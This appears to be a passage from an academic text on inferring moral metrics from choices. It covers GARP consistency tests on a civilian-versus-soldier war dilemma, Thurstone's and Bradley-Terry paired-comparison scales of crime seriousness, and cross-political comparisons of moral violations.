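
### Why passing means that a function fits

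Anyone who always picks the outcome with the highest value satisfies GARP, because a violation would require some outcome to have a higher value than itself. Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of choices from such lines satisfies GARP, then maximizing some continuous function that always rises with more of either good would produce all the choices. The function can also be concave, which means that saving more people never has increasing returns.

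The proof shows how to build the function. Each choice gets a score u and a positive multiplier λ, and the value of any outcome x is the lowest of the numbers

u + λ × (cost of x − cost of the choice),

with one such number for each choice, worked out at that choice's prices. Dziewulski and colleagues find the scores by starting with the choices that nothing else beats and working down, making each score low enough and each multiplier large enough to respect the comparisons already made. GARP guarantees that this never gets stuck.

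Suppose that the person in the war example had picked (2, 4) from the first line and (4, 2) from the second. Neither outcome was affordable when they chose the other, so there is no contradiction. We can set both scores to 0 and both multipliers to 1, which gives

v(c, s) = the lower of (2c + s − 8) and (0.5c + s − 4).

Both choices have a value of 0, and nothing else on either line has a higher value, so the function fits.

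The function c × s also fits, since it too peaks at (2, 4) on the first line and at (4, 2) on the second. But the two functions imply different exchange rates. At (3, 3), a civilian is worth one soldier under c × s and half a soldier under Afriat's function. Passing the test therefore shows that a moral metric exists but doesn't identify it.

The result also depends on the assumption that saving more people is better, since complete indifference would otherwise fit any choices at all.

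### The war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues used GARP to test moral judgements. They recruited 1,745 American adults online and described a war between two countries that one side was certain to win. The winning side could keep fighting with conventional weapons, which would kill soldiers, or bomb cities, which would kill civilians but end the war sooner. It could also combine the two, and participants chose the combination that felt morally right to them.

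Each participant judged 21 scenarios, in which between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged the same 21 scenarios in a different frame. In the basic frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the armies had forced the soldiers to join, so both groups were unwilling. In the other frame, one group was willing. For 845 participants, the civilians had supported the war, and for the other 900, the soldiers had volunteered. About half the participants saw the basic frame first.

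In at least one frame, 71% of participants chose a compromise that killed some civilians to save some of the soldiers. Most participants also chose consistently. When both groups were unwilling, 71% had no GARP violations, and in each of the other frames 77% or 78% had none.

To see how hard this was, Guzmán and colleagues simulated people who picked options at random, and others who answered each scenario by copying a randomly chosen participant. The second group is the tougher benchmark, because it responds to the number of lives at stake exactly as the real participants did on average, but without a single person's values behind its answers. A further group answered perfectly consistently except for one random mistake. The results for the basic frame were:

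| Group | Median violations (out of a possible 152) | Share with none |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0 | 71% |
| Participants who made compromises | 0 | 59% |
| Consistent except for one random mistake | 1 | 39% |
| Copying a random participant each time | 45 | About 0% |
| Random choice | 61 | About 0% |

The 71% figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes people who always chose the same extreme, and such choices can't violate GARP. In the basic frame, 14% of participants spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios and 17% saved every soldier. Together they make up over two-fifths of the participants without a violation. The best evidence of consistency is that 59% of compromisers had no violations, since compromises give people many opportunities to contradict themselves.

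Guzmán and colleagues then fitted a function to the average answers. It has what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution:

v(c, s) = α^k × c^(1 − k) + (1 − α)^k × s^(1 − k), where k = 1/σ.

Here α is the weight on civilians, and σ measures how strongly the choices respond when the number of soldiers saved per civilian changes. The exchange rate is again the slope of v in c divided by its slope in s. The factor 1 − k appears in both slopes and cancels, leaving

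soldiers per civilian = (α / (1 − α))^k × (s / c)^k.

If equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, the second factor is 1. When both groups were unwilling, the estimates were α = 0.61 and σ = 1.99, so a civilian was worth (0.61/0.39)^(1/1.99), or about 1.25 soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, α was 0.80 and σ was 1.88, which gives about 2.1. This is lower than the ratio of the weights, 0.80/0.20 = 4, because the rate also depends on σ. When the civilians had supported the war, the rate was almost exactly 1. The rate also changes with the numbers saved. In the basic frame, it rises to about 2.5 when four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, and falls to about 0.6 when four times as many civilians as soldiers survive.

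These rates are averages and may not describe any actual person. A group in which some people always spare the civilians and others always save the soldiers would also appear to compromise on average. The rates also depend on the frame, since 78% of participants changed some of their judgements when the willingness of one group changed. These participants apparently thought that volunteering matters morally, so pooling the two frames would make consistent judgements look contradictory. The way of asking can matter even when the facts stay the same, as *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgements can fully reverse from one task to another.

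### The dispute with Greene

The results seemed to contradict the psychologist Joshua Greene's influential dual-process theory. According to this theory, the thought of killing a bystander sets off an emotional alarm, while people use slower reasoning to count the lives saved. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the alarm is a demand people can't weigh against anything else, though they called this speculative and asked for a test. If they were right, people should compromise only by accident, but 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times.

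Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), that the theory leaves room for compromises and for judgements that depend on the number of lives at stake. He cited later work on how people combine emotion with a concern for the best outcome.

Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, argued that Greene had overlooked their main point, that people's compromises are consistent. Merely responding to the number of lives at stake still produces dozens of violations, as the simulated copiers showed. The later work that Greene cited dealt with how acceptable people find extreme options and described no process for picking the best compromise. Cosmides and colleagues concluded that no version of the dual-process theory can explain the results.

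That conclusion seems too strong, because a person with two processes can still satisfy GARP. Suppose emotional alarm grows steadily with the number of civilians killed, reasoning adds a value for each life saved, and the person picks the option with the best total. Their choices maximise a single function, so they will satisfy GARP. Cosmides and colleagues could fairly reply that this is their own theory, but then the dispute is about what counts as a dual-process theory.

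Guzmán and colleagues also argued that conscious reasoning couldn't produce consistent compromises, because a person would have to remember up to 435 earlier comparisons. But a person could follow a simple rule without remembering any of them. Someone who always made the smaller of the two numbers saved as large as possible, and broke ties by the total saved, would choose many compromises and never contradict themselves.

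This disagreement doesn't matter much for inferring a metric, because GARP tests whether a function fits the choices, whatever process produced them. Even worms seem to choose their food as if they had such a function, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

A consistency test is useless if nobody can fail it. For example, if one person chooses from the lines 2c + s = 8 and 2c + s = 10, no pair of choices can violate GARP, because everything on the second line is unavailable in the first situation. A violation is possible only if the lines cross. The lines in the war example cross at about (2.67, 2.67), and a violation occurs only if the person picks more than 2.67 civilians from the first line and fewer than 2.67 from the second. Someone who picked a random point on each line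 would do this with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so they would pass eight times in nine.

It therefore makes sense to report how often random choices would fail the test, a measure of power that the economist Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) did so for an experiment on altruism with real money. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and an anonymous stranger. A token could be worth more to one than to the other, which changed the price of giving. Most students made eight decisions, and the 34 in the last session made eleven.

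Only 18 of the students violated GARP or a related axiom, and only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. Among simulated random choosers, 78% failed with eight decisions and 95% with eleven. Andreoni and Miller also simulated people by combining the real students' answers, and 76% of these failed with eight decisions and 86% with eleven. This second check matters because a test that catches most random choosers may catch few people who stick to the extremes. Guzmán and colleagues recount that one research team couldn't use economists as a comparison group because many of the economists chose the same extreme every time to avoid embarrassing violations.

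About 23% of the students kept everything, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more from it. All three patterns satisfy GARP, including complete selfishness, so passing the test doesn't show that someone was acting on moral values.

A test can also be too strict. Suppose lives come only in whole units, and in each of two situations a person can save either one civilian or one soldier. The person finds these equally right, and saves the civilian when that takes slightly more resources and the soldier when that does. The usual calculation counts this as a GARP violation, because both times the person could have saved the other one with fewer resources. But the leftover resources couldn't have saved anyone else, so the person made no mistake. Guzmán and colleagues avoided this problem by treating an outcome as strictly worse only when some option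 on the list saved more people of one kind and no fewer of the other.

### When more is not better

The assumption that more is better is plausible for lives but not for everything. In their last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how the tokens were divided and let the students choose what each token was worth, up to ten cents. Eight of the 34 sometimes chose less than ten cents, which cost both them and the stranger money. They mostly did so when the stranger would receive more than they would.

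Opinions are another example. Someone who rates from 0 to 10 how far they agree that human rights should never be compromised may think 7 is exactly right and both 5 and 9 are worse. The economist Avner Seror designed a test for such cases in *The Priced Survey Methodology* (2023). People answer the same survey several times. In the first round, they can give any answers they like. In each later round, they start from an extreme default, such as 0 on one question and 10 on another, and have to spend credits to move away from it. They never have enough credits to return to their first answers, and moving may take more credits on one question than on another.

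Someone whose ideal answers are 7 and 6 will want to go up from the default on the first question and down on the second. We can therefore treat movement away from the default within a round as a good that the person wants more of, and apply GARP as before. Seror proved that answers satisfy this version of GARP exactly when some continuous, concave function with a single peak would produce them. The peak is the person's ideal point, the answers they would most approve of.

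In a trial with 100 people, nine rounds and two questions about altruism and self-interest, the average efficiency index was 92%. The significance of this score depends on how random answers would score on the same rounds. Seror then estimated each person's ideal answer to each question and how much they minded departing from it. An ordinary survey measures only the ideal answers. Two people may give the same answer about altruism, but one may readily give it up to get closer to their ideal on self-interest.

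The method assumes that the first answers are close to the ideal. If someone answered carelessly in the first round, the later rounds may contain options they like better, and they would have no reason to spend all their credits.

### Absolute priority

Some people may hold moral views that no single scale can represent, however carefully they judge. For example, they may give one value absolute priority over another. Guzmán and colleagues describe one such rule, which is to spare as many civilians as possible and consider soldiers only to break ties. This rule has no continuous scale and no exchange rate between the two values, and neither does using waiting time only to break ties between patients.

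In the data, a person who gives civilians absolute priority spares every civilian, however many soldiers could be saved instead. 14% of participants did this when both groups were unwilling, and 36% did when the soldiers had volunteered. But anyone who thought a civilian was worth more than seven soldiers would have given the same answers, because no scenario offered more than seven soldiers for a civilian. Adding a scenario with 100 soldiers per civilian would only raise that limit to 100. The same problem arises with any finite set of choices from linear trade-offs like these. A person with absolute priorities still prefers more lives to fewer, so their choices satisfy GARP, and by Afriat's theorem some continuous function fits them.

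Choices can therefore refute absolute priority but never establish it. Someone who deliberately gives up one civilian to save seven soldiers doesn't hold the view. Someone who refuses has shown only that their exchange rate is above seven soldiers per civilian, so the investigator should report seven as a lower limit. Asking about outcomes that save the same number of civilians, such as (2, 3) and (2, 4), helps show whether soldiers count at all.

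The main reason to take absolute priority at face value is that some people cite it to explain why they refuse to trade, and treating their refusals as a very high exchange rate would misstate their reasons. The philosopher Ruth Chang also allows for absolute priority in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), where she treats some refusals, such as a refusal to sell a friendship, as comparisons between higher and lower goods.

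The priority of civilians seems to depend on the circumstances, which is one reason to doubt that it is absolute. The civilians were equally unwilling in both of the frames just mentioned, yet far more people spared all of them when the soldiers had volunteered. An exchange rate that rose past seven would explain this at least as well as an absolute rule. Absolute priority is also hard to maintain under risk. If it extends to small chances of death, then reducing one civilian's risk by one in a billion would justify letting any number of soldiers die. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it is willing to trade some risk to civilians for soldiers' lives.

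### Incomparability and parity

A person may also think that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good. They might think this about a plan to rescue 40 people from a flood and a plan to free 60 wrongly convicted prisoners. Chang distinguishes such incomparability from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit that would measure both options precisely. Options can be comparable without such a unit. Nobody has a unit for both honesty and kindness, but most people would say that avoiding a trivial lie matters less than saving someone's life.

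If the investigator forces a choice, incomparability can look like irrationality. Suppose the person in the war example thinks a civilian is worth between 0.4 and 2.5 soldiers, and can't narrow it down. All outcomes on the line 2c + s = 8 are equally good at an exchange rate of 2, and all those on the second line are equally good at 0.5. Both rates lie within the person's range, so no outcome on either line is better than the others on that line at every rate the person accepts. They can reasonably pick (3, 2) on the first line and (2, 3) on the second. These choices violate GARP, with an index of 0.875, but neither is a mistake by the person's own standards.

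The investigator could allow the answer "neither is better", but people might also use it for options that they find equally good. The small-improvement argument provides a way to check whether the options are equally good. Suppose someone says that neither rescuing 40 people nor freeing 60 prisoners is better. The investigator then improves the second plan so that it frees 61 prisoners, which is clearly better than freeing 60. If the original plans were equally good, the improved plan would be better than the rescue. So if the person still says that neither is better, the original plans weren't equally good.

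An exact tie appears in the data as a single point. If rescuing 40 people is exactly as good as releasing 60 prisoners, the rescue is better than releasing 59 and worse than releasing 61. Someone who can't settle on an exchange rate will instead answer "neither" over a whole range. If they think freeing a prisoner is worth between 0.4 and 0.8 times as much as rescuing a person, they will judge the release worse below 50 prisoners, better above 100, and neither in between. We can represent this person with a set of scales, one for each rate, and call an option better only if it scores higher on all of them. Releasing 61 prisoners then still counts as better than releasing 60, as it should. It would not if we gave each plan a range of values and called one better only when the ranges didn't overlap, because the ranges for 60 and 61 prisoners (24 to 48 and 24.4 to 48.8) overlap almost completely.

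Many philosophers conclude from such cases that the options are incomparable. Chang objects that this assumes what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. She argues for a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par". The distinction matters to her because she holds that we can't justify a choice between incomparable options, so if incomparability were common, we often couldn't use reason to decide what to do.

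Another argument for parity uses small steps. Freeing one prisoner is clearly less good than rescuing 40 people, so the two are comparable. If adding one more prisoner can't make a comparable pair incomparable, then freeing 60 prisoners is still comparable to rescuing 40 people, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. The weak point is the assumption about single steps, since removing one hair never seems to make a hairy man bald, but removing enough hairs does.

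A more modest explanation may be that "better" is vague, or that people have an exact exchange rate but don't know what it is. Random error can also produce a similar range of answers. An investigator can rule out some of these explanations by repeating the questions. A person who is guessing will sometimes prefer the rescue and sometimes the release, but someone who really judges neither option better should keep answering "neither".

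Parity and incomparability predict the same range of "neither" answers, so no pattern of choices can distinguish them. An investigator who has found a stable range can report it without deciding between the two. The data don't support replacing the range with its midpoint, however. For the person above, using the midpoint would set the value of freeing a prisoner at exactly 0.6 of a rescue and imply that freeing 67 is better than rescuing 40, a judgement they declined to make.

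## Building a scale of seriousness from paired judgements

If someone always gives the same answers about which of two crimes is worse, we can only rank the crimes. Answers that vary between occasions or people contain more information, because they presumably vary more when two crimes are close in seriousness. In 1927 Thurstone used this idea to infer the gaps between crimes from simple comparisons.

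### From votes to gaps

Thurstone began with an example in which 90% of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% say that B is worse than C. It seems natural to conclude that A and B are further apart in seriousness than B and C. To work out how much further, he needed a model of why the answers vary.

In his model, each crime has a fixed position on a scale of seriousness, but people sometimes perceive it as more or less serious than that. These errors follow a normal distribution, so small errors are common and large ones are rare. A person who compares two crimes picks whichever seems worse at that moment. Economists call this a random-utility model.

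Let a and b be the positions of two crimes, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their errors. If the errors are independent, the perceived difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean a − b and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The person judges A worse whenever the perceived difference is positive, so

P(A judged worse than B) = Φ((a − b) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

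The investigator knows the share of votes and has to work backwards. If x is the number for which Φ(x) equals that share, then

a − b = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

If the errors are equally large for every crime, the square root is the same for every pair and can serve as the unit, so the gap is x. A 90% majority then gives a gap of 1.28 and a 55% majority gives a gap of 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C.

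If the model is right, A and C should be 1.28 + 0.13 = 1.41 units apart, so 92% of judges should say that A is worse than C. If only 80% do, the gap between A and C is 0.84, which is smaller than the gap between A and B, and no three positions on a line fit all three gaps. When the gaps do add up, they form an interval scale. This scale has no meaningful zero, and finding one would require asking judges a different kind of question.

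### The 1927 study and its replications

Thurstone formed all 171 possible pairs from 19 offences and gave them to 266 students at the University of Chicago. The offences ranged from vagrancy to homicide and included bootlegging and seduction. The students had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if necessary. Forgery was judged more serious than bootlegging by 75.4% of them, which gives a gap in seriousness of 0.69 between the two.

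The 171 gaps are never perfectly consistent, so Thurstone averaged them. He first assumed that the errors were equally large for all the offences, and placed each offence by its average gap from the others, with vagrancy at zero. The students judged all four sex offences more serious than any of the property offences.

He then estimated the size of the errors separately for each offence and checked whether the formula reproduced the votes. Seduction had a position of 2.273 and a standard deviation of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. So

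(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94,

which means that 83% of the students should have judged seduction worse. In fact 82% did. The fit was sometimes closer than this, but in some pairs it was off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9.

Thurstone thought this was as good as one could expect with 266 students. That seems slightly generous, since chance alone would rarely produce an error of more than 6 points. He also used the same votes to place the offences, so he was not predicting new answers. Still, he had to fit 171 votes with only 19 positions and 19 error sizes, so a good fit was far from guaranteed.

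The scale placed rape first and homicide second in seriousness, although 56% of the students judged homicide worse when they compared the two directly. This could happen because the direct vote makes up only about a tenth of the calculation, and rape won by larger margins on average against the other offences. Under the model, however, a majority should always favour the offence that is higher on the scale, whatever the size of the errors. Thurstone suggested that the reversal might be due to chance, which is plausible because 56% is only about two standard errors above an even split. The direct vote seems better evidence of which crime these students considered worse, since it doesn't depend on how they compared either crime with other offences, such as vagrancy.

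The psychologist Clyde Coombs returned to the experiment in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later* (1967). In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (2000), Stone reported giving the same 171 pairs to 260 college students. Homicide was now at the top and vagrancy still at the bottom. The students rated seduction and bootlegging as less serious than the 1927 students had. Only bootlegging fell clearly outside the overall pattern, as one might expect long after Prohibition ended. Stone called the similarity over 70 years remarkable, but the correlation between the old and new positions was only 0.51. One set of positions accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, so the students' values may have changed a good deal.

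### A different assumption about error

The main alternative to Thurstone's model is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each crime a positive strength, and the chance that people judge A worse than B is

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If A has a strength of 9 and B has a strength of 1, we should expect 90% of people to judge A worse. The strengths only describe the odds of a vote, so they don't show that A is nine times as wrong.

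Taking logarithms turns the strengths into positions on a scale. The gap between two crimes is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for the worse crime. This is again a random-utility model, but the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution.

In Thurstone's illustration the odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 11 to 9 for B over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so they should be 11 to 1 for A over C, which is again a majority of 92%. The models differ more when a majority is overwhelming. To compare them, we can express each gap as a multiple of the gap implied by a 75% majority:

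| Share who judge one crime worse | Gap in Thurstone's model | Gap in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 |

Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, showed that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models can't both be exactly right if Thurstone's errors are equally large for all items. They discussed the Bradley-Terry model in a version due to Luce. But it would be hard to find out which model is right from votes on very different crimes, because few surveys are large enough to detect the difference between their predictions. Suppose 99% of people judge A worse than B, and 99% judge B worse than C. Then about one person in 10,000 should disagree that A is worse than C under the Bradley-Terry model, and about one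 in 600,000 under Thurstone's.

Very large majorities also give unreliable gaps. If one of 266 students dissents, Thurstone's model gives a gap of 2.67, and if three do, it gives 2.28. Two students switching sides therefore changes the gap by 0.39, whereas the same switch in an evenly split pair would change it by only 0.02. A unanimous vote would make the gap infinite.

Unanimous votes are a practical problem. In *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealand students and soldiers to compare ten crimes, from murder to using cannabis. So many votes were unanimous or nearly unanimous that Trynes had to use a version of the method for incomplete data. Including intermediate crimes therefore makes sense, because the investigator can then add up several moderate gaps instead of relying on one extreme vote.

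### What disagreement measures

People can agree completely about a tiny moral difference. Everyone would presumably say that stealing $101 is worse than stealing $100 if nothing else differs. A scale based on rates of agreement would therefore put an enormous gap between the two thefts, although hardly anyone thinks the extra dollar matters much.

Disagreement can also hide a large difference in perceived seriousness. Suppose everyone in a group considers shoplifting a minor wrong, while half consider abortion a grave wrong and the other half consider it no wrong. The group splits evenly on which is worse, so the two acts get the same position on the scale, although nobody thinks they are equally serious.

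Thurstone's full formula can deal with the two thefts. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave the standard deviation of the perceived difference as

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where r is the correlation between the two errors. Someone who takes an unusually harsh view of one theft will take an equally harsh view of the other, so r is close to 1 and the gap is small. If both standard deviations are 1, a 99.9% majority implies a gap of 4.4 when r is 0 but only 0.44 when r is 0.99. Unfortunately the votes can't reveal a separate r for each pair, because there would always be more unknowns than votes. Thurstone therefore had to assume the same correlation for all pairs.

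He also knew that divided groups were a problem for his model, which originally described one person making the same comparison many times. He admitted that applying it to many people who each make the comparison once was a weak point in the argument, and he considered this safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way".

People also disagree more about some crimes than others. In *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, Gottfredson (1981) reported how students rated 162 offences on a scale from 1 to 15. After he adjusted for unequal steps in the scale, the standard deviation was 0.84 for an armed robbery and 1.80 for a parent beating a young child. If two crimes are one unit apart and both have a standard deviation of 0.84, about 80% of people should judge the higher one worse. If both have a standard deviation of 1.80, only about 65% should. A method that assumes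 equal errors for all crimes would make the first gap look more than twice as large as the second, although both are one unit.

We can't avoid these problems just by studying one person. Somebody can compare the same weights hundreds of times without remembering their earlier answers, but anyone would remember having judged murder worse than fraud. People are also likely to make fewer errors when they think more carefully, and if a person never makes an error, their judgements give us only the order of the crimes, not the distances between them.

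### Defending the scale

Thurstone replied to part of this objection in advance. He wrote that a psychological scale is "at best an artificial construct", so there are no true gaps for his method to mismeasure. He defined the scale for a single person as the spacing that gives the errors a normal distribution. Stevens called such methods "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". He thought the interval scale was no better than the assumption behind it.

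Adams and Messick argued that the assumption can be tested. They mainly discussed a related method in which people sort items into ordered categories, such as "slightly wrong" and "very wrong". We can always give the answers about one crime a normal distribution by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. But the same stretching has to work for every other crime, and it may not. Requiring one kind of distribution to fit all the crimes provides the information about the gaps between them. Without any assumption about the shape of the distributions, all possible answers would fit and the scale would be only ordinal.

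A scale built from paired comparisons can be tested by checking whether its gaps add up, meaning that the distance between any two items matches the distance implied by people's direct comparisons of them. Thurstone treated this as a condition of all measurement in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*. The test is demanding when there are many crimes, and the Chicago votes came fairly close to passing it. But passing the test would show only that positions and errors can account for the votes, which could be true even if the positions had little to do with how much worse people consider one crime than another.

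Response times provide some independent evidence that people place wrongs on something like a scale and find nearby ones harder to compare. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, participants judged every pair of 20 moral violations. Their response times depended on how far apart the violations were in severity, as they do when people compare sizes or numbers. But an easy comparison doesn't always mean a large moral difference, since people would decide very quickly between stealing $100 and $101.

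In Trynes's second experiment, 51 people judged milder and more serious versions of the ten crimes, which differed in how much money the victim lost or how badly the victim was hurt. The crimes moved along the scale systematically as the harm changed. The scale therefore reflects something that matters morally, although this doesn't show whether the distances between crimes are right.

A better test would change how often people make errors without changing their values. An investigator could ask some people to answer quickly and give others plenty of time. The hurried group should make more errors, which should shrink all the gaps on its scale by the same factor. If the gap between fraud and theft shrank by half while the gap between theft and littering hardly changed, the spacing would depend on how people made mistakes. The investigator could also ask the same people directly which gaps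 are larger. If their answers regularly contradicted the scale, it would be hard to defend as a measure of what they think.

### Asking how much worse

In magnitude estimation, people state the ratios of seriousness themselves, so researchers don't have to infer the gaps from disagreement. The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used this method in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), and Stevens took up the idea of measuring such shared judgements in *A metric for the social consensus* (1966). Wheeler's *Conjoint Analysis of Crime Rankings* (2020) describes a 1977 American survey by Wolfgang that fixed the theft of a bicycle at 10 and asked people to score 24 other crimes relative to it. Wheeler's own analysis uses only the order of each person's scores, which is safe but discards the ratios.

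Sellin and Wolfgang believed that all crimes could be measured on a single dimension of seriousness. Gottfredson quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who doubted this in 1961. Merton asked whether one homicide equals ten petty thefts, or 100, or 1,000, and suspected that the question made no sense. In magnitude estimation, people answer a slightly different question. Someone who gives a petty theft 10 and a homicide 1,000 has judged one homicide to be 100 times as serious as one theft, but they may not think that thefts add up in a way that would make 100 of them as bad as a homicide.

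Different methods tend to agree about the order of crimes. Trynes's ranking, for example, was similar to one that an earlier New Zealand study had obtained by magnitude estimation. The methods agree less about the spacing between crimes. In 1962 the psychologist Gösta Ekman compared Thurstone's method with one based on ratios for moral judgements, and found that Thurstone's scale was roughly the logarithm of the ratio-based one.

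Four crimes with scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, but on the original scale the last gap is four times as large as the first. Thurstone's method would produce the equal spacing if errors grew in proportion to seriousness, so that people confused crimes at 40 and 80 as often as crimes at 10 and 20. In that case the scores could be right and the assumption of equal errors wrong. Alternatively, people may choose numbers that rise faster than the seriousness they perceive.

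Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) offer a way to think about such conflicts. They compared magnitude estimates with category ratings, which also disagree. In their theory both come from the same underlying value s, but through different functions:

rating = J₁(s)

magnitude estimate = J₂(s).

The theory requires each function to rise with s, but neither has to be a straight line. If this is right, we can't read the size of a gap directly from either kind of number.

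Asking people which of two steps is larger could help decide between the two spacings. For the crimes with scores of 10, 40 and 80, the step from 40 to 80 is larger than the step from 10 to 40 if the scores are right. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 40 is twice as large as the step from 40 to 80. Given the results of *Reluctance to Downplay*, the investigator should again ask the question both up and down the scale.

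Graded comparisons combine the two approaches. People say which of two crimes is more serious, as in Thurstone's method, and also how much more serious it is. In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988), 80 students judged all pairs of ten crimes, both with and without grading the difference. Across pairs, the average graded answer correlated very highly with the share of students who judged one crime more serious than the other, and the resulting scales resembled those of Thurstone and Coombs.

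Larger stated differences went with larger majorities, which seems to support the defence of Thurstone. Borg, however, treated the graded answers as direct estimates of how likely people are to judge one crime worse. On this view, a student who calls murder "much worse" than fraud may partly be expressing how certain the judgement is. The two methods would then agree because they share a weakness, and both would exaggerate the difference between stealing $100 and $101.

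The averages fitted Thurstone's model excellently, but Borg also looked at the individual answers and found that 69% of the averaged data combined the answers of distinct subgroups. Members of these subgroups divided the crimes into sets and treated crimes from different sets as incomparable in seriousness. Borg concluded that the scale describes a regularity in the population. It may not describe any particular person's judgements, so an investigator can't simply use the group's moral metric as that of an individual.

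### Comparing moral violations across politics

Paired comparisons can still show how far groups agree. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2023) used them to test the moral foundations theory of psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. According to the theory, moral intuitions rest on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberals mostly emphasising the first two and conservatives giving more weight to the other three. Much of the evidence for the theory comes from a questionnaire in which people rate how relevant abstract considerations are to their moral thinking.

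Blumenau and Lauderdale instead asked people which of two specific acts was worse. One pair was a man lying about how many days he had taken off work and a man leaving his dog out in the rain as punishment. Each of the 74 acts violated one of the five foundations. The survey company YouGov put the questions to 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States, and each person compared six pairs. They could also answer that the two acts were about the same, which they did in 26% of the British comparisons and 32% of the American ones.

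The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for these ties. In a simplified form, let d be the gap between the first act and the second, and let t be a threshold. Then

P(first act worse) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − d))

P(second act worse) = 1 / (1 + e^(t + d)),

and the remaining probability goes to "about the same". If t is 0.5 and the acts are equally serious, 38% of people should choose each act and 24% should call them the same. If the first act is one unit more serious, 62% should choose it, 18% should choose the other and 20% should call them the same.

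The model is also hierarchical, which means that it estimates the acts and the foundations together:

severity of an act = average for its foundation + deviation for that act.

The deviations come from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates from the data. When there are few answers about an act, the model moves its estimate for that act towards the average for the act's foundation. This adjustment matters because each act appeared in only about 256 British comparisons, spread over many other acts. It also prevents a few unanimous answers from producing an infinite gap between acts.

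The foundations explained only 37% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States. On average, people judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse than violations of authority and loyalty, but the categories overlapped a lot in severity. The averages depend on which acts the researchers chose. The examples of sanctity violations may have been more extreme than the examples of disloyalty, and nobody knows what a representative set would look like.

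To compare political groups, Blumenau and Lauderdale gave each group its own severity for every act and estimated the correlation between them. They then ran a second experiment in which 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the usual questionnaire:

| | Left and right | Strongly left and strongly right |
|---|---|---|
| Specific acts, Britain | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Specific acts, United States | 0.91 | 0.82 |
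| Questionnaire items, United States | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The contrast is striking, even though the figures for the questionnaire are uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.35 runs from −0.07 to 0.69. Rating scales can't explain the contrast, since people compared pairs in both experiments. Blumenau and Lauderdale attribute it to the difference between judging specific acts and reflecting on abstract principles. People may choose principles that support their politics, or they may imagine different cases. One person reading "a lack of respect for authority" may think of a rude child, and another of a soldier who disobeys orders.

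Some differences between the groups did go in the direction the theory predicts. For example, people on the right objected somewhat less to violations of care than people on the left did. But on average they still judged those violations worse than violations of loyalty or authority.

The high correlations partly reflect the choice of acts. The psychologists who wrote the original descriptions avoided overtly political content and references to particular social groups. Blumenau and Lauderdale had a good reason to use these descriptions, since a single example about abortion could make liberals and conservatives look further apart than they usually are. But the two sides may agree that it's worse to be cruel to a dog than to lie about a day off, and still disagree deeply about abortion.

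A correlation between groups also doesn't measure how well the scale fits each member. The 74 acts form 2,701 pairs, and each person judged six of them. Borg found his subgroups only because every student had judged every pair, so a survey like this one could contain similar subgroups without anyone noticing.

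## Finding exchange rates from stated trade-offs and behaviour

A health minister couldn't use a scale built from paired comparisons alone to decide between preventing deaths and curing deafness. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so its numbers don't show how many cures make up for one death. The minister also needs anchors, which are reference states with fixed numbers. Health economists usually set full health at 0 and death at 1.

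### Why the anchors matter

Suppose that comparisons have placed three illnesses at 1, 2 and 4, with higher numbers for worse illnesses. Once we know where full health and death lie on the same scale, each illness gets a disability weight:

weight = (illness − full health) / (death − full health).

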